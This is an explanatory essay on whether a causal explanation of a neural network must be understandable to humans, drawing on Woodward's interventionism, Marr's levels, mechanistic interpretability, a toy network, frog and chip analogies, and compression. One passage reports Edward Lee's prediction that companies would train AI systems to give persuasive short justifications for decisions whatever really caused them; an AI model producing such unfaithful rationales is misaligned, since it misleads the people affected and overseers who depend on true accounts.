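# Must a causal explanation of an AI model be understandable to humans?

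## What it means to explain a model causally

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers that training has adjusted, and much less on rules that a programmer wrote. Large language models, which underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. Anyone with a model's file can read every number in it and record every step of arithmetic the model carries out. Even so, many researchers who build and study these models say nobody understands how they work.

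If they are right, a full record of a system can fail to explain it. An explanation may have to leave out most of the record, and a person may also have to be able to follow what remains. People often treat these two requirements as one, but the difference matters in practice because much of the research on explaining networks aims at safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues 2026), a survey of that research, describes the hope that knowledge of a model's inner workings will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour that tests of its outputs can miss.

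### A network written out in full

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, a small calculation that takes in some numbers and outputs one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule replaces any negative sum with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and they stay fixed once training ends. A unit's output is called its activation, and it varies with the network's input. A forward pass is one complete run of the network, from input to output.

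Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each of which is either 0 or 1, and three units. Unit p has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of 0, so it adds the inputs. Unit q has the same weights and a bias of −1. The output unit, y, has a weight of 1 for p, a weight of −2 for q and a bias of 0. When both inputs are 1, p is 2, q is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The inputs have only four possible combinations, so a small table can list every possible forward pass.

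| a | b | p = max(0, a + b) | q = max(0, a + b − 1) | y = p − 2q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The nine parameters and the four rows are a complete inventory of the network, an account that lists every element and its state without selecting among them. One row with its arithmetic written out is a computational trace, the complete inventory of a single run.

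A language model does the same sort of thing on a much larger scale. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters, according to *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* (Millière and Buckner). Its inputs are numbers that stand for pieces of text, and each forward pass produces a probability for every piece that could come next. Researchers can still list all of the model's parts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that observations of a network are exact, that experiments on it repeat perfectly, and that a researcher can change any internal value at will. A biologist studying a cell has none of these advantages. The main limit is access, because companies keep the weights of many leading models private, so outsiders can study only the models' behaviour.

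### Causes and interventions

A causal explanation says why something happened, or how a system does something, by citing what that causally depends on. In *Causal Explanation in Biology*, the philosopher of science Ross divides an explanation into the explanandum (the thing to be explained), the explanans (whatever does the explaining), and a dependence relation that connects them. In a causal explanation this relation is causal, but Ross allows for other kinds, such as mathematical dependence.

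Stating the explanandum is harder than it looks, because the explanation can depend on what the outcome is contrasted with. Ross gives the example of a group of fruit flies with brick-red eyes. Different genes may explain why the eyes are brick-red rather than white and why they are brick-red rather than scarlet. Similarly, the small network outputs 0 when both inputs are on. It outputs 0 rather than 1 because b is on as well as a, and switching b off would give 1. It outputs 0 rather than 2 because q is active and its weight is negative.

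Ross takes the notion of a cause from James Woodward, whose 2003 book *Making Things Happen* has also influenced a good deal of writing on neural networks. On Woodward's view, called interventionism, X causes Y if, in at least some background circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. An intervention changes X from outside, in such a way that any effect on Y has to run through X. A rooster's crow does not cause the sunrise, because silencing the rooster would not change the sunrise. The intervention doesn't have to be one that people can carry out, so the Moon's position counts as a cause of the tides even though no one can move the Moon.

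Researchers can carry out the intervention in a neural network. If both inputs are on and they hold q at 0 while leaving p alone, the output changes from 0 to 2, so q is a cause of the output. When only a is on, the same intervention changes nothing because q is already 0. A single intervention with no effect therefore does not show that a component has no causal role.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes what a causal explanation requires on Woodward's account. It requires a true general relationship between cause and effect that continues to hold under at least some interventions, and starting values from which, given that relationship, the outcome being explained follows. Together, these must show how the outcome would have differed if the starting values had been different. Woodward calls this answering "what-if-things-had-been-different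 questions". Factors that make no difference are left out, so an explanation of the electric field around a charged wire doesn't mention the wire's colour.

The formulas at the top of the table meet these conditions for the small network. The 70 billion parameters of Llama 2 and the rules for combining them seem to meet the conditions too, since the conditions do not limit the number of variables or mention a reader. Anyone who thinks the parameters explain nothing therefore needs a further requirement.

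### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that people can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical or software parts that carry out the procedure. For example, a cash register solves addition problems. Its algorithm might be to add columns of digits from the right and carry, and its implementation might be gears or a chip.

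For the small network, the goal is to output 1 when exactly one input is on. The algorithm is to count the inputs that are on and subtract two if both are. The implementation is the nine parameters, the arithmetic, and the machine that runs the network. Different algorithms can achieve the same goal. Another network could have one unit that computes max(0, a − b), a second that computes max(0, b − a), and an output that adds them. It would match the original on all four input combinations, but it would compare the inputs instead of counting them.

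In a trained network, the implementation is the level that researchers know fully, provided they have the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this explicitly and look for explanations at the other two levels. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call treating the forward pass itself as the algorithm a trivial application of Marr's scheme, because it leaves open what the activations represent and what procedure the arithmetic carries out.

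*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) counts the computational level as the well-understood part, because people write the training objective themselves. For a language model, that objective is to predict the next piece of text. This suggests that a model will do better when the right answer is a common string of text, even on tasks where frequency should not matter. In experiments the paper reports, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, which appears less often in writing. The training objective explains this difference without any look inside the model. But knowing what training rewarded does not show how the finished network counts letters, and Millière and Buckner argue that the objective, even together with a model's architecture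 and size, is not enough to explain its performance.

### Mechanistic interpretability

The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to supply the missing level by finding the internal mechanisms that produce a neural network's behaviour. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined the name while at OpenAI to set the work apart from methods that only highlight which parts of an input mattered. A standard example of a mechanism is the induction head. Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because certain components find an earlier "A" and others pick up whatever came after it.

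*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces the field's idea of a mechanism back to Woodward and Marr, among others, and argues that researchers took on causal commitments when they set out to reverse engineer networks. But Saphra and Wiegreffe find that people apply the label "mechanistic" not only to research that discovers causal mechanisms but also to any research that looks at a model's internals, to any work by one particular community, and to interpretability research in general. Some researchers would require a mechanistic explanation to give the complete causal pathway from input to output. Explanations based on induction heads would not meet this standard, because they leave open how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

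Definitions also differ on whether humans must be able to understand the explanation. A 2024 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning described the field as "reverse engineering the algorithms implemented by neural networks into human-understandable mechanisms". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, requires that a mechanistic explanation break the behaviour into localised parts, predict new examples and survive tests by intervention. Its definition ties the explanation to a particular behaviour and set of examples, but does not require that humans understand it.

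Fazl Barez, the first name on the workshop definition, also led the 2026 survey, which moves the clause about human understanding out of its criteria for mechanistic work. Those criteria are that the work engages with a model's internals and establishes causal claims by intervention. A later passage adds that the methods are "largely human-centric", in that researchers want an understanding that people can reason with. This seems to describe researchers' aims, and the criteria themselves include no subjective standard of clarity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also leave the human recipient out of their definition, which asks for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to real entities, trace causes step by step and could turn out false. Elsewhere they say that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person who receives it.

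### Four questions to ask of an explanation

It helps to ask separate questions about a single explanation, such as the claim that the small network counts the inputs that are on and subtracts two if both are on.

Researchers call the match between an explanation and a network faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish matching a network's outputs from matching the steps that lead to them. The counting account does both. An account on which the network compares its inputs would also get all four outputs right, but it would be false of this network. It implies that both inner units are at 0 when both inputs are on, but their actual values are 2 and 1.

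The counting account is selective. It omits the order in which the computer calculates p and q, the format in which it stores the weights, and many other details. Ross treats selection as a separate problem from dependence. Dependence determines what counts as a cause, and selection determines which of those causes belong in the explanation of a particular outcome. In a network, selection usually produces a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is said to carry out a particular task.

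If a model has only four possible inputs, a program can check an explanation of it by trying them all. No program can try every text a language model might receive, but one can still verify the trace of a single run line by line.

A reasonable test of whether a person can understand an explanation is whether someone with suitable training can use it to answer a new question. For example, if the weight of −2 became −1, a reader who understood the counting account could work out that two active inputs would now give 1, so the network's output would indicate whether at least one input is on.

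The counting explanation of the small network meets every criterion, which is why such a small example can mislead. A complete inventory of a language model is true and a machine can check it, but it doesn't single out the parts that matter. A circuit with thousands of unlabelled components might be both true and selective and still be too hard for anyone to understand. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes this gap in its description of the field, in which researchers first find a minimal responsible part of the network and only then give its components an explanation that people can interpret. A simple explanation may also be easy to follow but false.

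The main positions disagree about which of these tests an explanation has to pass. Some hold that explaining means producing understanding in people, so an account that no trained person could follow is not yet an explanation. Others hold that the network's causal structure settles whether an explanation is good, and that a reader's difficulty with it doesn't count against it. A third group would accept explanations that only programs can use, as long as the programs can check them. Ross reports a similar split among philosophers over the selection of causes. Some consider the choice capricious, some think it depends mainly on the audience, and others, including Ross, consider it principled and largely objective.

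Requiring that humans be able to understand a causal explanation could rule out many explanations or few, depending on what networks turn out to compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, but do not argue, that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour if the explanations are good enough. Barez and colleagues cite researchers who have recently questioned whether human language can faithfully describe all of a network's meaningful computations.

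## Why a complete inventory may fail to explain

A law might one day require banks to reveal how their neural networks decide who gets a loan. In the talk *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, the computer scientist Edward Lee predicts that banks would comply by letting each customer download a file of several gigabytes that lists every arithmetic operation behind the decision. The file would be accurate and might satisfy a badly written law, but it would not help the customer judge whether a refusal was justified. Even Lee, who has written neural network programs, admits to having no clue how they reach particular decisions.

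The obvious problem is the file's length, which Lee emphasizes most. But even a much shorter file could have a problem. If a customer asked whether a higher income would have changed the outcome, and then whether her postcode counted against her, the bank would send her the same file both times.

### The argument in steps

The same point underlies a general argument against treating inventories as explanations:

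1. A causal explanation answers a question about why one thing happened rather than another, or about what would have happened if something had been different.
2. To answer such a question, an explanation has to indicate which elements of the system the answer depends on.
3. A complete inventory of the system is the same whatever the question.
4. So the inventory does not indicate which elements matter to the answer.
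5. So the inventory is not, on its own, an explanation.

Work in both philosophy and machine learning supports the idea that explanations answer questions. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes good scientific explanations as answers to "why" questions. *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard) builds a formal account on the interventionist idea that people explain things by asking and answering what-if questions.

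A computational trace is an inventory of one run, so it changes with the input but stays the same for every question about that run. When both inputs to the small network are on, the input b explains why the output is 0 rather than 1, and the unit q explains why it is 0 rather than 2. Both questions would be answered with the same row of the table, which doesn't indicate that b answers the first and q answers the second.

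Defenders of inventories can rightly reply that anyone with the weights can answer any what-if question by changing a value and running the network again, just as the loan customer could redo the bank's arithmetic with a higher income. But someone still has to decide which changes to try. With three units, there are eight ways to choose which to switch off, counting the choice of none, but with 300 units there are more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Explaining the network means using the inventory to find the informative changes.

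### A frog's genome

Suppose, by analogy, that a biologist has the complete DNA sequence of a frog that has just jumped to its left. The sequence was the same a minute earlier, when the frog was sitting still, and would have been the same if the frog had jumped right. So the genome cannot explain why the frog jumped left rather than right, or why it jumped when it did rather than a minute earlier. The explanation may be that a fly landed on its left.

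The genes are still causes of the jump in a weaker sense. Without the genes that build muscle, the frog could not have jumped. Those genes would help explain why frogs leap while newts crawl.

Now suppose this frog is blue and its siblings are green. A variant in a single gene may explain the difference by stopping the frog from making yellow pigment. The variant is irrelevant to the jump but relevant to the colour, so no single list of relevant genes would work for every explanation. The biologist would also have to find the variant, probably by comparing the frog's DNA with its siblings', because nothing in the sequence marks it as relevant.

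The jump and the colour illustrate different failures. The genome does not contain the cause of the frog's jump to the left, because it doesn't include the fly or the state of the frog's nerves. A network's weights have the same limitation. They are the same for every prompt, so on their own they can't explain why a model answered one prompt with "Paris" and another with "Rome". A computational trace also includes the input and all the activations, so it contains whatever the output depended on. The equivalent for the frog would be a record of every molecule in and around it during the second before the jump. The trace is therefore more like the genome in the colour case, where the cause is on the list along with a great many other things, so the jump does not show that a full trace explains nothing.

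*Wormholes* (1998) points out that biologists already knew almost the entire DNA sequence of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but this knowledge did not explain the worm's behaviour. For the worm to move toward a source of the chemical diacetyl, the products of many genes have to build and operate a motor circuit. The paper also stresses the need to specify which behaviour is in question, because detecting diacetyl and moving toward it are different abilities.

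An older dispute about heredity is closer to the case of the trace. Under Mendel's laws, genes come in pairs, and a parent passes on only one of each pair to each offspring. *Reductionism Redux* (Rosenberg, 1997) sets out an argument that several philosophers and biologists have used against reducing biology to chemistry. They hold that the movement of chromosomes during meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, explains this pattern most fully. A description of what every molecule does in meiosis would cover everything the chromosomes do, but they think it would explain the pattern less well.

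Genomes also come up in debates about interpretability, but to make a different point. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* compares using mechanistic interpretability for AI safety to trying to cure diseases by understanding every gene in the human genome, though it grants that the approach is incredibly powerful when it works. The objection is mainly to the method and the effort it takes, and a method that takes too much effort can still produce good explanations.

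### Systems that researchers know completely

If a complete inventory were enough to explain a system, researchers should have little trouble explaining the systems they have fully inventoried. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording co-wrote two relevant papers, one about a computer chip and one about neural networks.

In their 2017 paper about the chip, Kording and Eric Jonas asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience could recover the workings of a machine that engineers already understand. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) identifies the machine as the MOS 6502, the microprocessor behind the Apple II and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had mapped its roughly 3,510 transistors and every connection between them, so the data had no gaps or measurement noise. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the chip much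 as neuroscientists analyse a brain.

In the lesion analysis, Jonas and Kording removed transistors and checked which games still ran. Some removals stopped one game but not another because the transistors did general jobs, such as decoding instructions, that only one of the games used. This result could be mistaken for the discovery of a *Donkey Kong* transistor. They also measured tuning curves, which in neuroscience relate a neuron's activity to some feature of what an animal perceives or does. Transistors appeared to be as selective as neurons in the sensory cortex. With Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal, they traced flows of information between transistors but did not identify the chip's functional blocks, such as the unit that does arithmetic. Seol concludes that every pattern was statistically real but none was informative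 about the computation.

The lesion result is the most useful here because a lesion is an intervention. Removing the transistor stops *Donkey Kong*, so the transistor is a cause of the game's running. This helps explain why the game runs rather than crashes, but not why the chip is running *Donkey Kong* rather than *Space Invaders*, because the chip has the same transistors whichever game it runs and the difference lies in the program. So a researcher can correctly identify a cause by experiment and still be wrong about what it explains.

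The study supports the claim that an inventory is not already an explanation, but it gives no reason to think that a fully known system might lack an explanation. It shows that one set of methods failed to get from the inventory to an explanation, and others might do better. The chip's engineers also have a good explanation of how it works: it repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

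Seol draws a more pessimistic lesson for AI. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has about 175 billion parameters, some 50 million times the number of transistors in the chip, and Seol argues that the extra complexity can only make matters worse. But size may not be why the methods failed. By Seol's own diagnosis, they lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and engineers who have such a theory can understand a chip with 3,510 transistors.

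Biologists have had a complete map of the worm's nervous system since 1986, but Seol notes that the map alone never gave them a full account of how the worm turns sensation into behaviour. Lee adds that researchers have since found substructures with specific functions among its 302 neurons, including one that switches the worm from one class of action to another, so the map seems to have been a useful starting point.

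In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) consider networks that recognise images or play Go. They have full access to such networks, but report that neither they nor anyone they know feels they grasp how one classifies an image as a cat or a dog. They find it far easier to understand the code that defines and trains the network, and this code can be fewer than 100 lines long.

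Lillicrap and Kording suspect that understanding requires a compact description, and that some systems may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules is unbeatable. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. A few rules help, but any short list leaves out a lot of information. Networks that recognise everyday objects may also lack a compact description, because so many facts about the world do not follow from one another, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the compressed versions either.

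An inventory that fails to mark what matters can be fixed by marking it, but that won't help if nearly everything matters a little, because no selection will be both short and accurate. This problem seems most serious for broad questions, such as how a network recognises objects in general. An explanation of why it labelled one photograph a cat rather than a dog might need much less detail.

The training code may help explain how the network came to tell cats from dogs, but it doesn't explain why the network got a particular picture wrong, because the code is the same for every photograph. Lillicrap and Kording roughly compare the training code to the genome. They hope that people can understand how genes set up a brain and its rules for learning, even if what the brain later learns is too complicated to describe.

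### A valid explanation but not a good one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the computational trace, which is the full computation that turns an input into an output, the "straightforward explanation" of that output. Every network f has one for every input x, and it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y, where y is the output.

They count it as a valid mechanistic explanation because it meets all four conditions in their definition. To decide whether it is also a good explanation, they assess it against a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties they take to indicate truth.

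| Virtue | What it requires | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A good fit with the observed data | Yes |
| Consistency | No internal contradictions | Yes |
| Unification | One account that connects many observations | No, it treats each input separately |
| Simplicity | A short or compressible account | No, it does not compress the weights at all |
| Fruitfulness | Successful predictions of new data | No |
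| Being hard to vary | No small edit that would improve the account | No, small changes to single weights rarely affect performance |
| Lawfulness | Appeal to general principles | No |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues of an explanation are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, and they conclude that the trace is not a good explanation.

Their formula for being hard to vary shows how irrelevant detail counts against an account. They score an explanation E as

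log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. A trace makes the observed output certain, so Acc(E) is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score is just −k(E). Any edit that shortens the account without making the output less certain is an improvement. If the bank's network would have refused the loan even with each weight rounded to four decimal places, the remaining digits are a pure cost.

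However, a trace is very hard to vary as a proof that the network outputs exactly y, since changing one digit makes the arithmetic wrong. It is easy to vary as an answer to a coarser question, such as why the bank said no rather than yes. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. They add that an explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise as well as useful signal. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system will want more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly.

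Others disagree about whether a trace counts as an explanation at all. Lee says that it does not, and borrows a comparison from the philosopher John Searle. If everything that happens follows from the laws of physics, someone could in principle account for the outbreak of a war in terms of protons and electrons, but nobody would find the account useful. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls walking through a network's operations one by one a common and valuable kind of explanation in the classroom, but one that fails to give human-intelligible answers to the questions people actually have. In the argument that Rosenberg reports, chromosomes explain heredity "most fully", which also leaves room for the molecules to explain something.

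The trace seems better described as a poor explanation than as no explanation, because it can be used to answer some questions very well. Suppose the same model gives different outputs for the same input on two computers. An engineer can compare the two traces and find the first step where they differ, which may be a difference in rounding. How a computer stores numbers is irrelevant to most questions about a network, but it would explain this difference. The frog's genome is better described as no explanation of the jump to the left, because it leaves out the cause altogether. Some philosophers would go further and say that complexity alone never stops a true causal account from explaining.

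Whether a complete inventory counts as an explanation can matter in practice. Lee discusses the right to an explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. Most legal scholars seem to think this right is unenforceable as written. If lawmakers replaced it with an enforceable right but did not say what makes an explanation adequate, a bank could argue that its multi-gigabyte file was enough.

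### Causes missing from a list of single neurons

A complete inventory contains too much. In *Causal reductionism and causal structures*, Grasso, Albantakis and colleagues (2021) argue that an inventory can also leave out causes if it lists the causes of each element one at a time. They argue against causal reductionism, the view that accounting for the firing of every neuron in a brain leaves no further causes to find.

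Their example also involves frogs, but it is a separate argument from the one about genomes. The simulated frogs jump left or right to eat small bugs on either side. Their predator, the super-bug, is a left-bug and a right-bug fused at the tail. A frog escapes a super-bug by firing its left and right motors together, which makes it jump over the bug.

A species called F3 has three central neurons. The left one responds to left-bugs, and when it fires without the middle one, the left motor fires with probability 0.8. The right neuron works the same way on the other side. The middle neuron responds only to super-bugs and makes both motors fire with probability 1. A list of what caused each neuron to fire will include the super-bug, as the cause of the middle neuron's firing.

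Another species, F2, behaves the same way but has no middle neuron. A super-bug makes both of F2's central neurons fire, and together they make both motors fire with probability 1. A list of what caused each single neuron to fire would include the left half of the super-bug for the left neuron and the right half for the right neuron, but not the super-bug as a whole. Yet F2 frogs detect and escape super-bugs just as well as F3 frogs do.

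Grasso and colleagues compare F2 with a pair of F1 half-frogs, each with one central neuron. If a left half-frog and a right half-frog are side by side in front of a super-bug, each leaps to its own side and both escape by luck. The neuron-by-neuron list of causes is the same for this pair as for F2, but only F2 has a mechanism for escaping super-bugs.

Grasso and colleagues tell these cases apart by calculating the effect of cutting a mechanism in two. For F2, they calculate the probability that both motors fire, given that both central neurons have fired. This probability falls when they separate the neurons, so they count the two neurons as a single mechanism, with the super-bug as its cause. For the pair of half-frogs, the cut makes no difference. Since the single-neuron account is enough to predict what all the frogs will do, they conclude that predicting a system is different from knowing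 what caused what.

They also find that a cause can be stronger when the system is described more coarsely. In another small simulated system, treating two input units as one unit with three states raised the measured causal strength between an output and its cause from 0.46 to 0.56.

How far this counts against inventories depends on what they include. The calculations use only the wiring and the firing probabilities, both of which a complete inventory would contain. Someone who examines the neurons only one by one will miss the super-bug. Not everyone will accept the principles that the method takes from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by Tononi, one of the paper's authors. But the basic point does not depend on the theory. On the interventionist view, the super-bug is a cause of the F2 frog's jump, because the frog would have stayed put if nothing had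 been there. Researchers who test a network's units one at a time may similarly miss groups that matter only in combination.

### Selection without a human reader

The inventory argument refers to questions, answers and elements of a system, but not to people. It requires an explanation to indicate which elements matter, but not necessarily in a way that anyone can understand.

Suppose a program searches the bank's network and returns a list of the 40,000 units that made the difference between refusal and approval. All the other units could have had different values without changing the decision. For a different question, the program would return a different list. This account is selective in the way the argument requires, but it would be hardly more useful to the customer than the original file.

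Leaving things out can help a program as well as a person. If the small network had 20 inputs instead of two, with p and q each adding all of them, a program would have to go through 1,048,576 combinations to check every possible run. If it could use the fact that the output depends only on how many inputs are on, it would have to check only 21 totals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a method called compact proofs that measures an explanation's simplicity in a similar way, by how much computation it takes to verify a guarantee about the model's performance rather than by what a person finds simple.

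An argument that explanations must be selective therefore needs a further premise to show that they must be understandable to humans, and several writers supply one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a compressed zip file may be no easier to understand than the original, and they reserve the word "explanation" for compressions that facilitate understanding. Lee defines an explanation as a short algorithm, where "short" means a few dozen steps at most, because people cannot reason through more. In a study of how people use the concept, Joseph Spino and Jonathan Waskan found signs that people with extensive science training think an explanation must be able to make an event intelligible. Someone could accept this finding but doubt that these people's expectations settle what an explanation requires.

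Lee's requirement also brings a risk. Lee expects that if the law demanded explanations convincing to people, companies would train AI systems to produce a persuasive argument of no more than a dozen steps for any decision, whatever had really caused it.

Lillicrap and Kording say only that meaningful understanding has "so far" been tied to compactness. They allow that other intelligent beings might find ways to reason about systems with no compact description, and suggest that superhuman AI systems might one day understand a trained network that humans never could. An account that only those systems could follow might still identify exactly the elements that matter to a question, and the inventory argument is no reason to reject it.

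## The case for requiring human understanding

Anyone who denies that the program's list of 40,000 units explains why the bank refused the loan has to show that explanation involves people. The arguments that it does concern what explanations are for, how much they depend on the concepts and purposes of whoever receives them, and which of their uses require a human reader.

### Understanding as the aim of explanation

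An explanation that nobody could ever understand has no clear purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations "vehicles for understanding" and, following the philosopher Henk de Regt, hold that scientists explain phenomena in order to understand them. Understanding also has to belong to someone, since a file can contain every fact about a network without understanding it.

In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson sets out de Regt's distinction between three things that people call understanding: the feeling of having understood, the ability to use a theory, and the understanding of a phenomenon that comes from having an adequate explanation of it. De Regt argues that scientists cannot understand a phenomenon without being able to use the relevant theory. He uses "intelligibility" for the value scientists place on the qualities that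 make a theory usable, and it depends partly on the scientists' own skills. On this view, researchers who can't work anything out from an account of a network do not yet understand the network, even if the account is accurate.

A student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming without understanding why the planet is warming. Páez takes this example in *Axe the X in XAI* from de Regt, who thinks the student must also grasp how the greenhouse effect connects the cause to the result. Páez explains grasping through the work of the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who hold that understanding a phenomenon means being able to tell what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward's account of causal explanation uses the same what-if questions, but on this view of understanding, a person has to be able to answer them.

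Researchers can test whether people understand an explanation. In a 2021 experiment that Páez describes, van der Waa and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system with different kinds of explanation. The participants then tried to identify the factor behind a piece of advice and predict the system's advice in new situations. Those who saw the system's rules got better at identifying the factor but not at predicting. Those who saw only counterfactuals, which describe how a change in the situation would have changed the advice, did no better at either task than people who saw no explanation. So people can receive relevant information about a system and still not understand it. Developers may often miss this problem. In a survey by Keane and colleagues that Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included any study of users.

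But an account that nobody understands may still be an explanation. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that people understand a phenomenon when they grasp a correct explanation of it. This suggests that an explanation can exist before anyone grasps it, just as a fact can be true before anyone knows it. The list of 40,000 units might then be an explanation that nobody can grasp yet.

The best reply is probably that the word "explanation" refers to something with a function. Suppose someone asks the way to the station and receives a list of every muscle contraction the walk requires. The list might be accurate, but it would fail as directions because no one could follow it. The two sides disagree largely about whether explanations are more like directions or more like facts.

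Páez would give up on explanation and aim for "understandable AI" instead. Accounts of scientific explanation usually require an explanation to be true, and Páez doubts that anyone can give a true explanation of a deep network's predictions. Páez would accept surrogate models, simpler models that approximate the original and need only be "true enough". For example, a short series of questions about income and debt might reproduce the bank's network's decisions for most applicants.

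This seems to give up too much. A surrogate can match a network's outputs while working differently, so people who rely on it may go wrong in the cases where the two diverge. Páez's doubts rest partly on the claim that nobody can verify the weights in a network's inner layers, but anyone with the model's file can read them. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also make understanding depend on use, but they still require truth. Thompson gives a reason to require it, which is that people can fully understand and use an incorrect theory.

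### Why a zip file does not explain

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's summary, people understand a set of observations if they have an explanation that compresses the data and lets them reproduce it or predict more. For an ideal pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of positions. Purely random data has no regularities, so nobody can compress it, and on this view there is nothing in it to understand.

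A zip file also compresses data, but it usually explains nothing. For example, a zip program could greatly shrink a list of the outputs that the 20-input version of the small network gives for every combination of inputs. It would replace repeated strings of data with short references to earlier copies. A person could shrink the list even further with the rule that the output is 0 if no inputs are on, and otherwise 2 minus the number that are on.

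A computer could recover the whole list from either the rule or the zip file. But with the rule, a person can see immediately that switching on a sixth input would lower the output from −3 to −4. To learn this from the zip file, the person would have to unpack it and look up the two entries, because its references record where strings of data repeat, not what an input does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that the zip file shows being short is not enough. But a critic could say that the file fails because its parts do not correspond to causes in the network, not because people cannot understand it. A program could not use those parts to trace the effect of an intervention either. A better test would be a compression that tracks the network's causes but that no person can follow. People who disagree about the list of 40,000 units would probably disagree about that case too.

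### Concepts and purposes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations theory-laden because the best explanation of a network depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and expectations. They also call them value-laden because the best explanation depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it.

A sparse autoencoder relies on theoretical assumptions, even though it seems to let researchers work from the data alone. It is a second network that learns to break a model's activations into separate features, ideally with one concept for each, without being told which concepts to look for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one has already assumed that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by simple addition. Some versions also assume that a feature's activation will rarely be both small and important. Researchers choose such assumptions because they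 think the assumptions fit the data, or because they expect the results to be easier for people to understand.

Interpreters have to choose how to measure precision as well as how precise to be, a point Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit to the researcher Nora Belrose. The right measure depends on the explanation's purpose, and the network alone does not settle it. Suppose a simplified account of the bank's network predicts applicants' credit scores to within one point on average. That may be precise enough to forecast the bank's total lending, but it could still give the wrong decision for many applicants near the cut-off, including the customer who wants to know why the bank refused her.

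Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, build a similar dependence into the idea of opacity. They follow the philosophers Paul Humphreys and Carlos Zednik in calling a system opaque to someone who does not know its "epistemically relevant elements". These are robust patterns that underlie the system's behaviour and matter to what the person wants to find out. An engineer looking for a bug may need to know about a rounding error, while the loan customer may need to know how much her postcode affected the decision. The same network can therefore be opaque to only one of them. Kästner and Crook assume that any information that reduces opacity by revealing such elements can serve as an explanation.

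Philosophers dispute whether a cause's relevance depends on the audience, and this definition is consistent with part of each side's view. The patterns exist in the system whether or not anyone cares about them, but a pattern is epistemically relevant only if it matters to someone.

### A causal diagram with random labels

Causal diagrams have a reputation for being easy to interpret. In a well-known example, arrows run from the season to both rain and sprinkler use, from each of these to a wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to a slippery one. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that much of this apparent ease comes from the labels on the variables.

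Wentworth replaces the labels in a causal diagram with random strings. A program that used the diagram would calculate the same results, because the mathematics doesn't depend on the labels. But a person could no longer tell what the diagram was about. The same arrows could show how the season affects exercise and the temperature of a bedroom, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its internal variables to things in the world, which a causal diagram without labels doesn't do. The connection also has to use concepts that the reader has, because a label in a language she can't read would be no more use to her than a random string.

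Labels can also mislead, because someone may name a variable "tree" when it does not reliably track trees. Wentworth thinks this is as hard to check for a labelled diagram as for a unit in a neural network. When a unit has no label, readers can at least see that they don't know what it represents.

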